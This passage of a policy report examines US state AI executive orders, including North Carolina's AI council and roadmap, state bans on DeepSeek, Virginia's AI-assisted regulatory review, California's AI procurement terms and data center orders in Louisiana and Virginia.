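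Stein's order creates an AI Leadership Council of at least 25 members to advise the governor, with seats for companies, universities, consumers, local government and four state legislators. Members are unpaid, and their recommendations need a two-thirds vote. The council had to deliver a statewide AI roadmap by June 30, 2026.

The order also creates an AI Accelerator inside the state's Department of Information Technology (NCDIT). The accelerator writes the state's AI governance framework and risk assessment method, and it tests new uses of AI in government. These jobs could conflict, because the office that judges whether a project is too risky is also required to move projects forward.

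Each agency in the governor's Cabinet must form an AI oversight team of at least four people and propose at least three uses of AI within 180 days, a deadline that fell on March 1, 2026. The order only encourages other state agencies to submit proposals. *Governor Stein Announces Executive Order on AI* (2025) went further than the order's text, as Louisiana's announcement did, by describing an oversight team for "each state agency".

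NCDIT's *Approval & Participation* describes two approvals for each proposal, a review by a steering team and then final approval by the chief information officer of the agency involved. The agency then works with companies and universities for 60 days to develop and test the idea, according to Carolina Public Press's *AI solutions target of NC government acceleration*. No project appeared to have begun when that article came out. By the time the Carolina Journal published *IT oversight meeting focuses on broadband, AI, cyber risks*, a dozen agencies had submitted proposals and some projects were active. This doesn't show whether every Cabinet agency submitted its required three proposals.

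The council kept to its schedule. In January 2026 it discussed the December 2025 presidential order on state AI laws and saw no conflict with its own work, according to that month's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). It adopted the roadmap on June 9 by 16 votes to 1. Hannah Drummond, vice president of the state's AFL-CIO labor federation, cast the only vote against it, and the June minutes give no reason. NCDIT released the roadmap on July 1, according to *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026).

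The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* has 17 goals and 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a target date between September 2026 and December 2028. Many concern schools, jobs and data centers. The recommendations about government's own AI are the best evidence of how far the state had carried out Stein's order, because the council had to describe what was still missing.

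The council found that the oversight teams consisted of leaders who already held other roles. It therefore wants each Cabinet agency to appoint an AI liaison who spends at least half their time overseeing AI and has enough authority to enforce standards. The target date is December 2027, more than two years after Stein ordered the teams.

The council also found that agencies were still relying on ordinary data and security rules, which it considers a poor fit for AI. It proposed minimum statewide standards, with a target of September 2026, that a system must meet before an agency deploys it and throughout its use. Agencies would monitor every system for problems such as bias and declining accuracy. In September 2025, Stein had already told the accelerator to write a governance framework and a risk assessment method. Ten months later, the state had its council and teams but still lacked the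 AI-specific standards they were supposed to apply.

For benefits programs, the council recommended that AI never make the final decision on a person's eligibility and that agencies disclose any use of AI in the process. It set a target date of March 2027.

Much of the roadmap depends on people Stein does not control. The council's co-chairs wrote that most recommendations would require the state to redirect existing money and that others would need new funds, and they called the legislature's support "crucial". The council includes two members of the legislature's majority leadership, Senator Todd Johnson and Representative Jake Johnson, but both missed the January meeting and the June vote. The legislature set up a bipartisan AI caucus in June 2026, which may give the proposals another way to win legislators' support.

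### What the public can see

Unlike the Mississippi and Louisiana orders, Stein's order requires the accelerator to publish an inventory of high-risk uses of AI. The accelerator can define "high-risk", but the definition must include systems that handle sensitive or personal data and systems in fields such as policing, education and health care. By December 2026, the roadmap would add other uses that directly affect residents and give people a way to comment on them.

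Some states already publish such lists. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council cites Maryland's public dashboard, which shows 75 uses of AI and 52 systems, and Connecticut's list of 31 systems. A list of named systems is more useful to outsiders than Mississippi's totals, because a resident or reporter who knows of a missing system can point it out.

In September 2025 the Raleigh newspaper The News & Observer asked all of North Carolina's state agencies for detailed records of their AI use and guidelines. By April 2026 only the treasurer's department, the Department of Public Instruction and the Department of Agriculture had supplied any, according to a report carried by Government Technology (2026). Voters elect the heads of all three, so none belongs to the Cabinet, to which Stein's order applies most strictly. Some other agencies, including the Department of Labor, said they had no such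 records. NCDIT already required agencies to keep an AI inventory and update it at least once a year, so the slow response points to a problem with disclosure, record-keeping, or both.

### What the orders leave out

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, reviewed the AI orders of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., around the start of 2025. Its analyst Madeliene Dwyer, who discussed the results in StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency*, found that governors generally acknowledged that AI could do harm, favored small pilot projects and wanted planning before wide use. But states tended to define AI differently, and only Maryland, Oregon and Washington explicitly made civil rights a priority.

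Dwyer's most important recommendation was stronger risk management, including checks before an agency deploys a system and monitoring afterward. One of CDT's main worries is that a system that helps decide who receives benefits could exclude the people who need them most. An inventory can show that such a system exists, but someone still has to test its decisions. CDT also recommended putting senior officials such as chief privacy officers on AI task forces and giving pilot projects clear goals.

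CDT found better examples in state legislation from 2024. It recommended New York's SB 7543 and Maryland's SB 818 as models because both require detailed reporting and impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people. Governors could order the same assessments for the agencies they direct, so many orders are weak on this point by choice rather than because of legal limits.

The 2025 orders fill these gaps unevenly. Mississippi's order lists fairness and accountability among the principles for future policy but does not mention civil rights or require monitoring. Louisiana's concentrates on the security and quality of data, and its acceptable use policy adds human review and a general aim of preventing discrimination. North Carolina's comes closest to CDT's advice. Its preamble calls civil rights "paramount", and the order requires a risk assessment method, protection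 of civil liberties and tracking of risks across agencies. But in mid-2026 the council was still asking for continuous monitoring of individual systems.

Missouri's 2026 order does not clearly go further. According to its official description, the Missouri Office of the Governor's *Executive Order 26-02* (2026), issued by Governor Mike Kehoe, a Republican, asks for a strategic framework for using AI in state government and a review of the state's business environment for AI. These are instructions to plan, and whether Missouri's agencies will test their systems for errors or discrimination depends on what the framework requires. Oregon's September 2026 order is more direct, with standards for frontier models.

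*Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026), by the nonprofit Code for America, found a similar imbalance across the country. States had moved quickly to issue orders, form councils and run experiments, but more slowly to put AI into regular operation and measure its effects. Government Technology noted in *Nearly All States Have Piloted AI but Value Is Unclear* (2026) that very few states had a way to evaluate whether their AI was of value to the public. North Carolina's order begins to address this by requiring the accelerator to report publicly each year on the results of each agency's projects.

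## Orders that ban AI products or put AI to work in government

On February 11, 2025, Governor Youngkin of Virginia signed Order 46, which banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state devices and networks. The ban was simple to carry out, and at least eleven other states had similar bans by mid-April. On July 11, Youngkin signed Order 51, which told state agencies to use AI to find regulations they could cut or shorten. The results of this review are hard to judge because Virginia had made most of its cuts before he signed the order.

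### Virginia's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's assistant became the most downloaded free iPhone app on January 27, 2025, according to NY1 (2025). Youngkin banned it fifteen days later, in an order that followed his December 2022 ban on TikTok and WeChat. The Governor of Virginia cited four findings by outside researchers:

- The app contained code that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States bars from operating there.
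- The iPhone version turned off a security feature, so it could send data without encryption.
- The model failed to block any of the harmful prompts in tests by the technology company Cisco.
- DeepSeek had left a database exposed, with over a million lines of sensitive information that included users' chat histories.

The findings about data make a reasonable case for keeping the app off a computer that holds tax or health records, although the order cites no instance of the Chinese government obtaining Virginians' data. Cisco's result is less relevant to state employees, since a model that answers harmful prompts is dangerous mainly when its user wants to do harm. Of the four findings, only Cisco's is about the model itself. The others concern DeepSeek's app and the company's handling of data, so they would not apply to a copy of the model that someone else runs.

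The order bars state employees and contract employees from downloading or using any DeepSeek application on state-issued devices, unless the secretary of public safety certifies a public safety purpose. Its rules for outside contractors and users of state wireless networks have no such exception.

Anyone who had the DeepSeek app on a state device had to delete it by February 12, the day after Youngkin signed the order. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency had to restrict access to DeepSeek's websites and applications, and every executive branch agency had to confirm compliance in writing by February 18. The order sets no penalty, but Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) makes violations grounds for disciplining the university's students and staff.

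Public universities disagreed about whether to apply the order to students. George Mason University and Virginia Tech barred students from using DeepSeek over campus networks, even on their own devices. James Madison University's chief information officer wrote that the order did not cover students, so the university would not block access (Bryan (2025), in *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek*). That seems to conflict with the order's rule that "no person" may use DeepSeek over state wireless networks. The university's best defense is probably the clause that lets bodies outside the core executive branch comply in the way that suits their own technology.

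### Orders, lists and memos

Texas was the first state to ban DeepSeek. On January 31, Governor Greg Abbott told two agencies to add it and five other apps to the state's existing list of prohibited technologies, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025). Governor Bill Lee of Tennessee also used an existing list, as the Office of the Governor of Tennessee's *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025) explains. Governor Kay Ivey of Alabama sent agency heads a memo, which Government Technology's *2 More States Ban DeepSeek From State Devices, Citing Risks* describes. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) lists twelve states that had acted by mid-April, including these nine:

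| State | Date in 2025 | Instrument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | January 31 | Addition to a list of prohibited technologies | Office of the Texas Governor |
| New York | February 10 | Ban announced by the governor | NY1 |
| Virginia | February 11 | Executive order | Governor of Virginia |
| Iowa | February 19 | Directive to one department | StateTech |
| Nebraska | March 5 | Executive order on software tied to the Chinese Communist Party | StateTech |
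| Tennessee | March 6 | Addition to a list of banned platforms | Office of the Governor of Tennessee |
| Oklahoma | March 21 | Ban by the chief information officer, at the governor's request | StateTech |
| Alabama | March 26 | Memo to agency heads | Government Technology |
| Kansas | April 8 | Statute | StateTech |

Most state employees had to delete the app whether the governor issued a numbered order or a memo.

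The wording of a ban affects how far it reaches. New York's ban covers only devices and networks that the state's technology office manages. The State University of New York (SUNY) therefore told its campuses that the ban did not formally apply to them, but it still directed its state-operated campuses to follow it, with an exception for research that campus officials approve in advance. Alabama's memo also covers "similar harmful technologies" and sets out how the state will identify and block them. It allows exceptions for law enforcement and essential services.

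In Texas, the legal form of a ban affects which exceptions are allowed and which devices are covered. A 2023 statute bans TikTok and similar social media from government devices, while DeepSeek is on the state's list of prohibited technologies because of the governor's directive. According to the Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology FAQs*, the statute allows exceptions only for law enforcement and information security. For products banned by the directive alone, a university president can approve an exception for a professor with a good reason. But the directive also covers personal devices that employees use for state business.

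### Why the ban spread so fast

Twelve states acted against DeepSeek within ten weeks largely because they had done this before. More than half of state governments eventually banned TikTok from their devices, according to Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*. Governors could reuse the lists, network filters and legal wording from those bans. A DeepSeek ban also required no new program and caused little disruption, since few agencies could have depended on an app that had been popular for only a few weeks.

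On March 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, urged governors in a letter to ban DeepSeek, according to Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Nebraska, Tennessee and Arkansas banned it within three days. The letter may have prompted them, but Texas, New York, Virginia and Iowa had already banned DeepSeek, and governors were also copying one another.

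The speed left little time for each state to weigh the evidence. Tennessee banned Manus, another AI tool, on the day it launched. The governor's office said Manus and DeepSeek produced biased output on race, gender, health and religion, but the office can't have had much experience with Manus by then. Oklahoma was more careful. Governor Kevin Stitt first asked a state agency to review DeepSeek, and the agency found that storing chat histories in China violated the state's data storage standard. That standard is a better basis for a ban because the state can apply it to any other product.

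BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* later counted at least seventeen states with some kind of government ban. That count overstates how many states have banned DeepSeek throughout their government, because it includes Pennsylvania, where BGR mentions a ban only by the state treasury.

### Private use and copies of the model

None of these bans stops private individuals or companies from using DeepSeek on their own equipment, and BGR found no American law that did. State employees can also generally use the app on personal devices, though in Texas the device must not be one they also use for state business.

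Deciding what counts as DeepSeek is harder. The company publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own servers, so an American company can build a chatbot on DeepSeek's model without sending users' questions to China.

Virginia's order probably does not cover such a chatbot. It bans applications "developed by" DeepSeek, and the American company would have developed this one. Virginia Tech seems to read the order similarly. It blocked DeepSeek's website and app but sent researchers who work with downloaded models to its computing center for guidance.

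In Texas, whether the state's ban on DeepSeek covers its downloadable model has depended on which university a researcher works for. McLarty (2025), in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance*, told the Texas A&M system that the state had not clarified this. He presumed that the ban did cover the model, because the state's list includes developers as well as apps. Texas A&M University's *Cloud Services and Research* still applied that rule in October 2025, but UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* lists only "DeepSeek (app)". McLarty's reading is better, since a February 2026 list from the state's transportation department, TxDOT (2026), names DeepSeek among prohibited developers. It is still unclear whether a ban on a developer extends to another company's product that contains the developer's model.

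This gap has grown as American companies have adopted Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that such models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among other users, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A state employee who avoids DeepSeek could therefore use a Chinese model inside an American product without knowing it.

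The federal government has tried to close this gap for its own civilian agencies. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party services that use its model, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The federal wording is clearer than Virginia's but harder to enforce. Agencies may struggle to trace which services use the model, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. States that copied the federal wording would have the same difficulty unless their vendors disclosed which models they use.

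Texas instead expanded its prohibited technologies list in January 2026. After a threat assessment by the state's new cyber command, Governor Abbott added more than two dozen companies, including the AI developers Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026)).

Jim Coyle, an executive at the security company Lookout, told Government Technology that bans on individual apps miss most of the problem. Millions of apps communicate with servers in China, he said, and governments should block the flow of data rather than single out DeepSeek or TikTok. Coyle has a commercial interest in broader controls, but three of the four findings in Virginia's Order 46 support his argument because they concern the security of users' data. A rule about where state data may go would address that risk for every app,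 and it would still let agencies use a copy of DeepSeek's model on an American server. A state that also distrusts the model itself would need a separate rule, based on tests of how the model behaves.

### How Virginia used AI to review its regulations

Order 51 grew out of a campaign that Youngkin began in 2022, when he created the Office of Regulatory Management and told agencies to cut 25 percent of the requirements in their regulations. A requirement is anything a regulation says a person or business must or must not do. Agencies had reviewed their regulations line by line to find cuts, according to the Lexington Institute's *Virginia Unleashes AI to Eliminate Unnecessary Government Regulations*. In 2025 the office hired a startup, Vulcan Technologies, to search with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision.

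Vulcan co-founder Tanner Jones said in Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) that the company incorporated in April 2025 and won the contract in May, after bidding about a tenth of what the consulting firm Deloitte had bid. The three-month contract was worth $150,000, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* (2025). The contract was already two months old when Youngkin signed Order 51, although the governor's office said that the order launched the pilot. The order mainly added duties for the agencies.

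The review worked roughly as follows:

1. Vulcan collected Virginia's regulations, along with statutes and court decisions, in one database and split the regulations into separate provisions.
2. AI agents matched each provision to the law behind it. They checked whether a statute required the provision or whether the agency had chosen it under power that the legislature had delegated.
3. The agents flagged conflicts, repetition and wordy passages, and drafted possible changes.
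4. Agencies received the results and decided what to change. They had four weeks to report their plans, according to The Center Square's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*.

Jones gave the example of an agency that charges a $300 fine under a repealed rule when the current statute sets the fine at $200. The agency would have to correct the fine. If the statute required the $300 fine, the agency could not lower it, however burdensome it seemed. The second step is therefore the most important, because it separates rules an agency can drop from rules only the legislature can change.

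People still made the final decisions. Reeve Bull, the director of the Office of Regulatory Management, called the tool "another set of eyes". An agency that accepted one of the tool's suggestions generally still had to submit the change for public notice and comment. Jones was more ambitious, telling VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and carry out the will of elected officials. But many of those officials are legislators, who gave the agencies their rulemaking power.

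Virginia agencies must review each regulation every four years, and Order 51 also requires them to use AI in reviews after December 31, 2025. According to the Lexington Institute, the AI must help them check whether each regulation is lawful, redundant, or too long, and whether neighboring states have similar rules. Government Technology's *Virginia to Use Agentic AI to Power Review of Regulations* (2025) reported that the order also gives people a role in these reviews.

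### What the AI review achieved

Virginia had already passed its target when Youngkin signed the order. Agencies had "streamlined" 26.8 percent of their requirements and cut 47.9 percent of the words in their guidance documents, which explain regulations, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). Youngkin then raised the target for requirements to 35 percent. The state's last count appeared in the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026), published as his term ended in January 2026:

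| Measure | July 2025 | January 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements streamlined | 26.8% | 35.7% | 8.9 |
| Words cut from guidance | 47.9% | 49.7% | 1.8 |

The AI tool accounts for at most the last column, and probably much less. The office wrote that the reductions in guidance documents came almost entirely from eliminating whole documents. The tool had suggested shortening most documents by 10 to 50 percent, but many agencies said they had run out of time to make the edits.

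The Department of Transportation accounted for nearly two-thirds of the requirements streamlined between the time Virginia first reached 25 percent and January. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management credited the department with 20,973 streamlined requirements at the start of that period and 43,773 at the end, but does not attribute the increase to AI. Two of the other four leading agencies recorded no further reductions. Some changes suggested by the AI may still have been going through public comment in January, so the count could leave out part of its effect.

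The governor's office had also expected AI to help struggling agencies reach the original 25 percent target. In January, 20 of 66 agencies were still short of it, including the Department of Health, which had streamlined 0.8 percent of its requirements.

The state's totals include requirements that were counted as "streamlined" but not removed. The housing department judged 98.5 percent of its 161,262 requirements critical to health, safety and welfare, so it estimated how much its building code changes would save on a typical new house and received credit for a 25.7 percent cut based on that estimate. That credit eventually reached about 48,000 requirements, or 40 percent of the state's total. Agencies also eliminated more than 57,000 requirements by dropping outside documents that their regulations had incorporated, some of which they no longer enforced.

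Cary Coglianese, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's program on regulation, told VPM News that figures like these can exaggerate the benefits, since nobody may read or care about the rules an agency deletes. The state says the whole campaign saves Virginians $1.4 billion a year, but it had already claimed $1.2 billion before the order. The governor's spokesman told Fox News that agencies calculate the savings themselves.

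The Office of Regulatory Management called the pilot highly successful but identified a weakness. Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the statutes that authorize them, and they almost never cite federal law. An AI tool must therefore search all of Virginia and federal law for the missing authority, which is slow and tends to produce false positives. An agency that trusted such a result could drop a rule that the law requires. The office proposed that agencies complete their citations, which would also help human reviewers.

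Coglianese wants governments to test several models and to monitor their performance more strictly as the stakes rise. Virginia could have begun by publishing how many problems the tool flagged, how many agency staff confirmed, and which regulations changed as a result. Readers would learn more about the AI from that information than from the 35.7 percent figure.

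## How governors reach private companies through contracts and permits

A governor who cannot regulate AI companies directly can still tell state agencies which companies to buy from and on what terms. The order binds only the agencies, but companies must accept the terms to win state contracts. Companies that build data centers also need permits, electricity and often tax breaks, some of which state agencies control. Governors used both routes in 2026, though neither affects companies that seek nothing from the state.

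### From an order to a lost contract

In a September 2023 executive order, California Governor Gavin Newsom told agencies to write guidelines for buying generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The state then turned the guidelines into rules for bidders. Under a 2024 version, the Department of General Services, which oversees state purchasing, would disqualify a bidder who failed to submit a factsheet on generative AI. A vendor who hid its use of AI could lose its contract.

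California dropped the factsheet in February 2025 and wrote its AI terms into its model contract. Under the newer rules, set out in the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025), bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they offer or risk disqualification. If a bidder discloses AI, the state can add special terms to the contract or reject the bid as too risky. Vendors could comment on draft AI terms covering disclosure, data sourcing and privacy, Industry Insider reported.

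A vendor that wants the contract has to decide how much of its business to change. If the state wants a record of every answer a chatbot gives, the vendor can switch on logging for that one customer. If the state objects to how the underlying model behaves, a separate version for California may cost more than changing the model for everyone. Terms about the model are therefore more likely than terms about logging to affect private customers.

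The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) predicts that companies will often apply California's AI purchasing terms beyond their state contracts, because they usually apply the state's standards everywhere, as they did with privacy. The comparison is loose, since California's privacy statute binds companies whether or not they sell to the state government, while a purchasing term binds only those that choose to bid.

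The state also has to enforce the terms. An agency can reserve the right to audit the vendor or test the product, or it can rely on the vendor's statements. Even then, a company that misstates its safeguards in a bid risks liability under laws against false claims and contract fraud, as Ropes & Gray point out. The state can also end the contract and, in serious cases, bar the company from future ones, though the company could still sell the same product to everyone else.

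### California's order of March 2026

Newsom tried to extend this system on March 30, 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies seeking state business. A company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards in at least three areas:

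- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
- models that display harmful bias, or that lack controls to reduce it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

The order's wording commits the state to very little. The certifications "may be incorporated" into contracting, but only where existing purchasing law allows. A company would have to explain its safeguards, but the order sets no standard they must meet. It also does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). However, the order refers to "entities seeking to do business with the state", so a certification could in principle cover even a company that sells the state no AI.

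The order creates no certification framework on its own, as a commentary in Industry Insider says. Several less accurate accounts make the order sound stronger. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) describes it as "establishing new requirements" for companies. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* is inconsistent, saying in a single sentence that the order will "explore" stronger standards and that it is "ensuring" companies meet them.

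Two other provisions could matter as much as the certifications. By the same July deadline, the Government Operations Agency had to recommend how the state could avoid contracts with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal decision to label a company a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the label improper, the two departments must issue guidance that lets agencies keep buying from that company. This provision followed a dispute in which the Defense Department labeled the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*.

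California had probably not adopted the certifications by September 18, seven weeks after the deadline. In the order he signed that day (State of California), Newsom listed what his 2023 order had produced, including purchasing guidelines, required training and pilot projects, but described the March order only by its aims. If the certifications had not been adopted, bidders that autumn still faced the 2025 disclosure rules but not the new certifications.

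### How much pressure state money can apply

The Government Contractor, a trade publication, calls California "one of the largest purchasers of technology services in the world". Bloomberg Government argues that AI vendors cannot give up the state's business. Newsom's order states that 33 of the top 50 AI companies are based in California, but that is poor evidence of the state's buying power, because a company based there can do very well without selling anything to the state government.

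The share of a vendor's sales that comes from the state is a better measure of a governor's leverage. That share could be very large for a company that makes software for benefits offices, and it is probably tiny for a developer whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of private users. Mississippi's inventory suggests why this is a problem for governors, since Microsoft and OpenAI supplied more than half of the projects on it. A change to one of their products would affect a huge number of people, but companies of that size can also most easily refuse a state's terms.

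In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic turned down terms that called for fewer restrictions on AI. California wants more safeguards, but it relies as the Pentagon did on vendors wanting government business. A state therefore cannot assume that companies will accept its terms.

States can increase their leverage by pooling purchases. California has been setting up shared contracts through which government bodies can buy generative AI for low-risk office work, as described in the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology Shared Services (SITeS) Procurement Process*. The contracts are meant to save time and money, but a vendor that fails to qualify for one loses access to many buyers. The state also has to write its AI terms only once.

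The federal government competes with the states for influence over the same vendors. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, set AI contract language to take effect on October 19, 2026, after making some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). A vendor can usually meet both federal and state terms if one set is simply stricter. If the terms conflict, the vendor may have to give up one customer or build two versions, and few companies would choose a single state over the federal government.

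Small vendors have the strongest complaint about these requirements, because writing policies, testing a model and paying a lawyer to check a certification cost roughly the same whether the contract is worth $150,000 or $50 million. Vulcan Technologies, the startup that reviewed Virginia's regulations, had a $150,000 contract, so a $30,000 certification would have used up a fifth of it.

Ropes & Gray is more hopeful and suggests that smaller companies may adopt California's standards to give their products credibility. That could work for a company trying to win its first large customer, though it would have to pay to meet the standards before knowing whether it will win any business. Self-certification costs less than an independent test but gives the state weaker evidence.

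California seems aware of the burden. In early 2026 its purchasing officials were consolidating the documents that bidders must submit, according to the California Department of General Services' *PART Meeting Recap* (2026). A sensible compromise would be to require independent tests only for systems that could do serious harm, such as those that help decide who gets benefits, and to accept a short statement for tools like those that summarize meetings.

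### What a state may demand as a buyer

A vendor that dislikes a purchasing term can also challenge it in court, but some constitutional limits on state regulation do not apply when a state buys or sells things as a private business would. This rule, called the market participant doctrine, developed as an exception to the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court has applied similar reasoning to federal preemption.

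The leading preemption case is *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), known as *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency had to clean up the harbor under a federal court's supervision. Its project manager negotiated an agreement with construction unions that ruled out strikes for ten years, and the agency would hire only contractors that accepted it. A builders' association argued that federal labor law preempted this condition. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because the agency was acting as the owner of a construction project and wanted it finished without interruption, and a private developer could have made the same demand.

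In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted Wisconsin's ban on buying from companies that had violated federal labor law three times within five years. The ban lasted three years. Wisconsin was trying to punish lawbreakers, but Congress had given that job to the National Labor Relations Board. The ban also had nothing to do with how well a company performed its contracts with the state.

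*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Three months after the state passed it, Congress adopted its own sanctions and gave the president the power to adjust them. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law because it interfered with that flexibility. It cited *Gould* in rejecting the idea that a state escapes preemption just because it is spending its own money.

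Together, the cases let a state choose what it buys but stop it from using its purchases to regulate unrelated conduct that Congress has taken charge of. A state may still have policy goals when it buys. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California applied the doctrine to rules directing state and local governments around Los Angeles to buy cleaner vehicles. The ruling helps Newsom, whose March order describes procurement as a way to "shape market behavior".

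A state might require any AI it buys for screening benefits applications to pass a test for unequal error rates among racial groups, and let its own auditors repeat the test. This requirement is close to the one in *Boston Harbor*. The state will be responsible if the system wrongly denies people benefits, so it has an ordinary buyer's reason to want the test. The vendor can still sell an untested version to anyone else. The requirement would probably survive even if Congress barred states from regulating AI, unless Congress also restricted what states may buy.

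If the state instead refused to buy from a company unless every AI product the company sells anywhere had passed the test, a hospital in another state would get a different product because of a contract it had no part in. This looks much more like Wisconsin's blacklist. The state might answer that a careless company is a risky supplier, but that argument gets weaker as the term covers products less related to the one the state is buying.

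This broader term would not necessarily fail today, because *Gould* and *Crosby* both involved a federal law that already dealt with the subject, and Congress has passed no general AI law. A challenger would probably have to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause instead, and *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) would help. Alaska had required buyers of state timber to process it in Alaska before shipping it out, and four justices said that a state acting as a seller could not control what happened after the sale. If Congress did pass a law preempting state AI rules, the broader term would be much more likely to fail.

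California's proposed certifications fall somewhere between these examples. A company would only have to explain its policies, but those policies would cover "their technologies", which may not be the ones California is buying. The plan to exclude companies that courts have found to violate privacy or civil liberties is riskier because it resembles Wisconsin's ban. California has a better defense than Wisconsin did, since Congress has not put one federal agency in charge of punishing all such violations. The state could strengthen that defense by excluding companies only for violations relevant to the contract, such as illegally selling customers' data when the contract is to hold the state's tax records.

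### Data centers, permits and tax breaks

Data centers give governors another way to pressure AI companies. On June 25, 2026, Governor Landry of Louisiana, who had briefly stopped state agencies from buying AI the year before, signed an order on power-intensive projects. It directs the state's economic development agency to write a Ratepayer and Community Protection Framework. Companies that want the state's sales tax exemption for data centers must then submit detailed attestations about how they will meet the framework's standards, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Louisiana Sets New National Standard for Responsible Industrial Growth*. The standards cover subjects including electricity customers, the grid, local jobs and tax bases, and natural resources. The agency had 90 days to propose criteria and a plan to carry them out.

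WBRZ's *Landry says new executive order aims to balance AI progress* (2026) reported that companies would have to file these reports before they could develop in Louisiana. The agency's announcement makes them a condition only of the tax exemption, which is more plausible for a governor's order. A company that pays the full sales tax could apparently build without filing them. Few would want to pay it, because servers are a large part of a data center's cost and companies have to keep replacing them.

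Landry also said the order would make power-intensive companies "fully fund" the power plants and transmission lines they need. He can make this a condition of the tax break, but Louisiana's elected Public Service Commission sets electricity rates. The legislature also has to authorize the exemption, so a company that meets every condition in the tax statute might argue that the governor has no power to add more. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on how much discretion the statute gives the agency.

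Governor Spanberger of Virginia signed her order on September 18, according to Heckt's *Spanberger presents slate of data center regulation proposals* (2026). Most immediately, it bars state agencies under her supervision from signing or requiring nondisclosure agreements that hide important facts about a proposed data center, such as public incentives or how much power and water it will need. The order also limits some state assistance for projects that would place large new demands on the grid, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026).

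The order's ban on secrecy does not currently bind local governments, as former U.S. attorney John Fishwick pointed out, and they often negotiate directly with data center developers. A county can therefore still promise a developer confidentiality, though the developer will find it harder to keep a project quiet once it needs the state's help.

Other parts of the order begin work that agencies must finish. *‘This industry won’t have carte blanche’* (Aton, 2026) lists a review of diesel backup generators, faster work on noise regulations and the designation of eastern Virginia as a "cooling-water-scarcity area". By late October the noise and generator directives were in effect, according to Newsroom America's *Spanberger Touts Crackdown on Data Center Backup Generators on NBC Nightly News* (2026), a report based on a release from the governor's office. Spanberger said the state would stop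 permitting what it had permitted in the past. The result for generators will depend on the review's findings and how much freedom existing environmental law leaves permitting agencies.

Spanberger left several of her most ambitious proposals to the legislature. She wants it to restrict on-site power plants that burn natural gas and to encourage data centers to develop clean energy, and she plans to seek both in 2027. Virginia had already used two other bodies to make data centers pay more:

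- The legislature created a tax on data centers' energy use through the state budget, according to a July 2026 press release from the Governor of Virginia.
- The State Corporation Commission, an independent regulator, ordered data centers to pay for transmission lines built only for them, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*. Spanberger had urged regulators to act in July, as the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure* (2026) explains, but she could not order the change herself.

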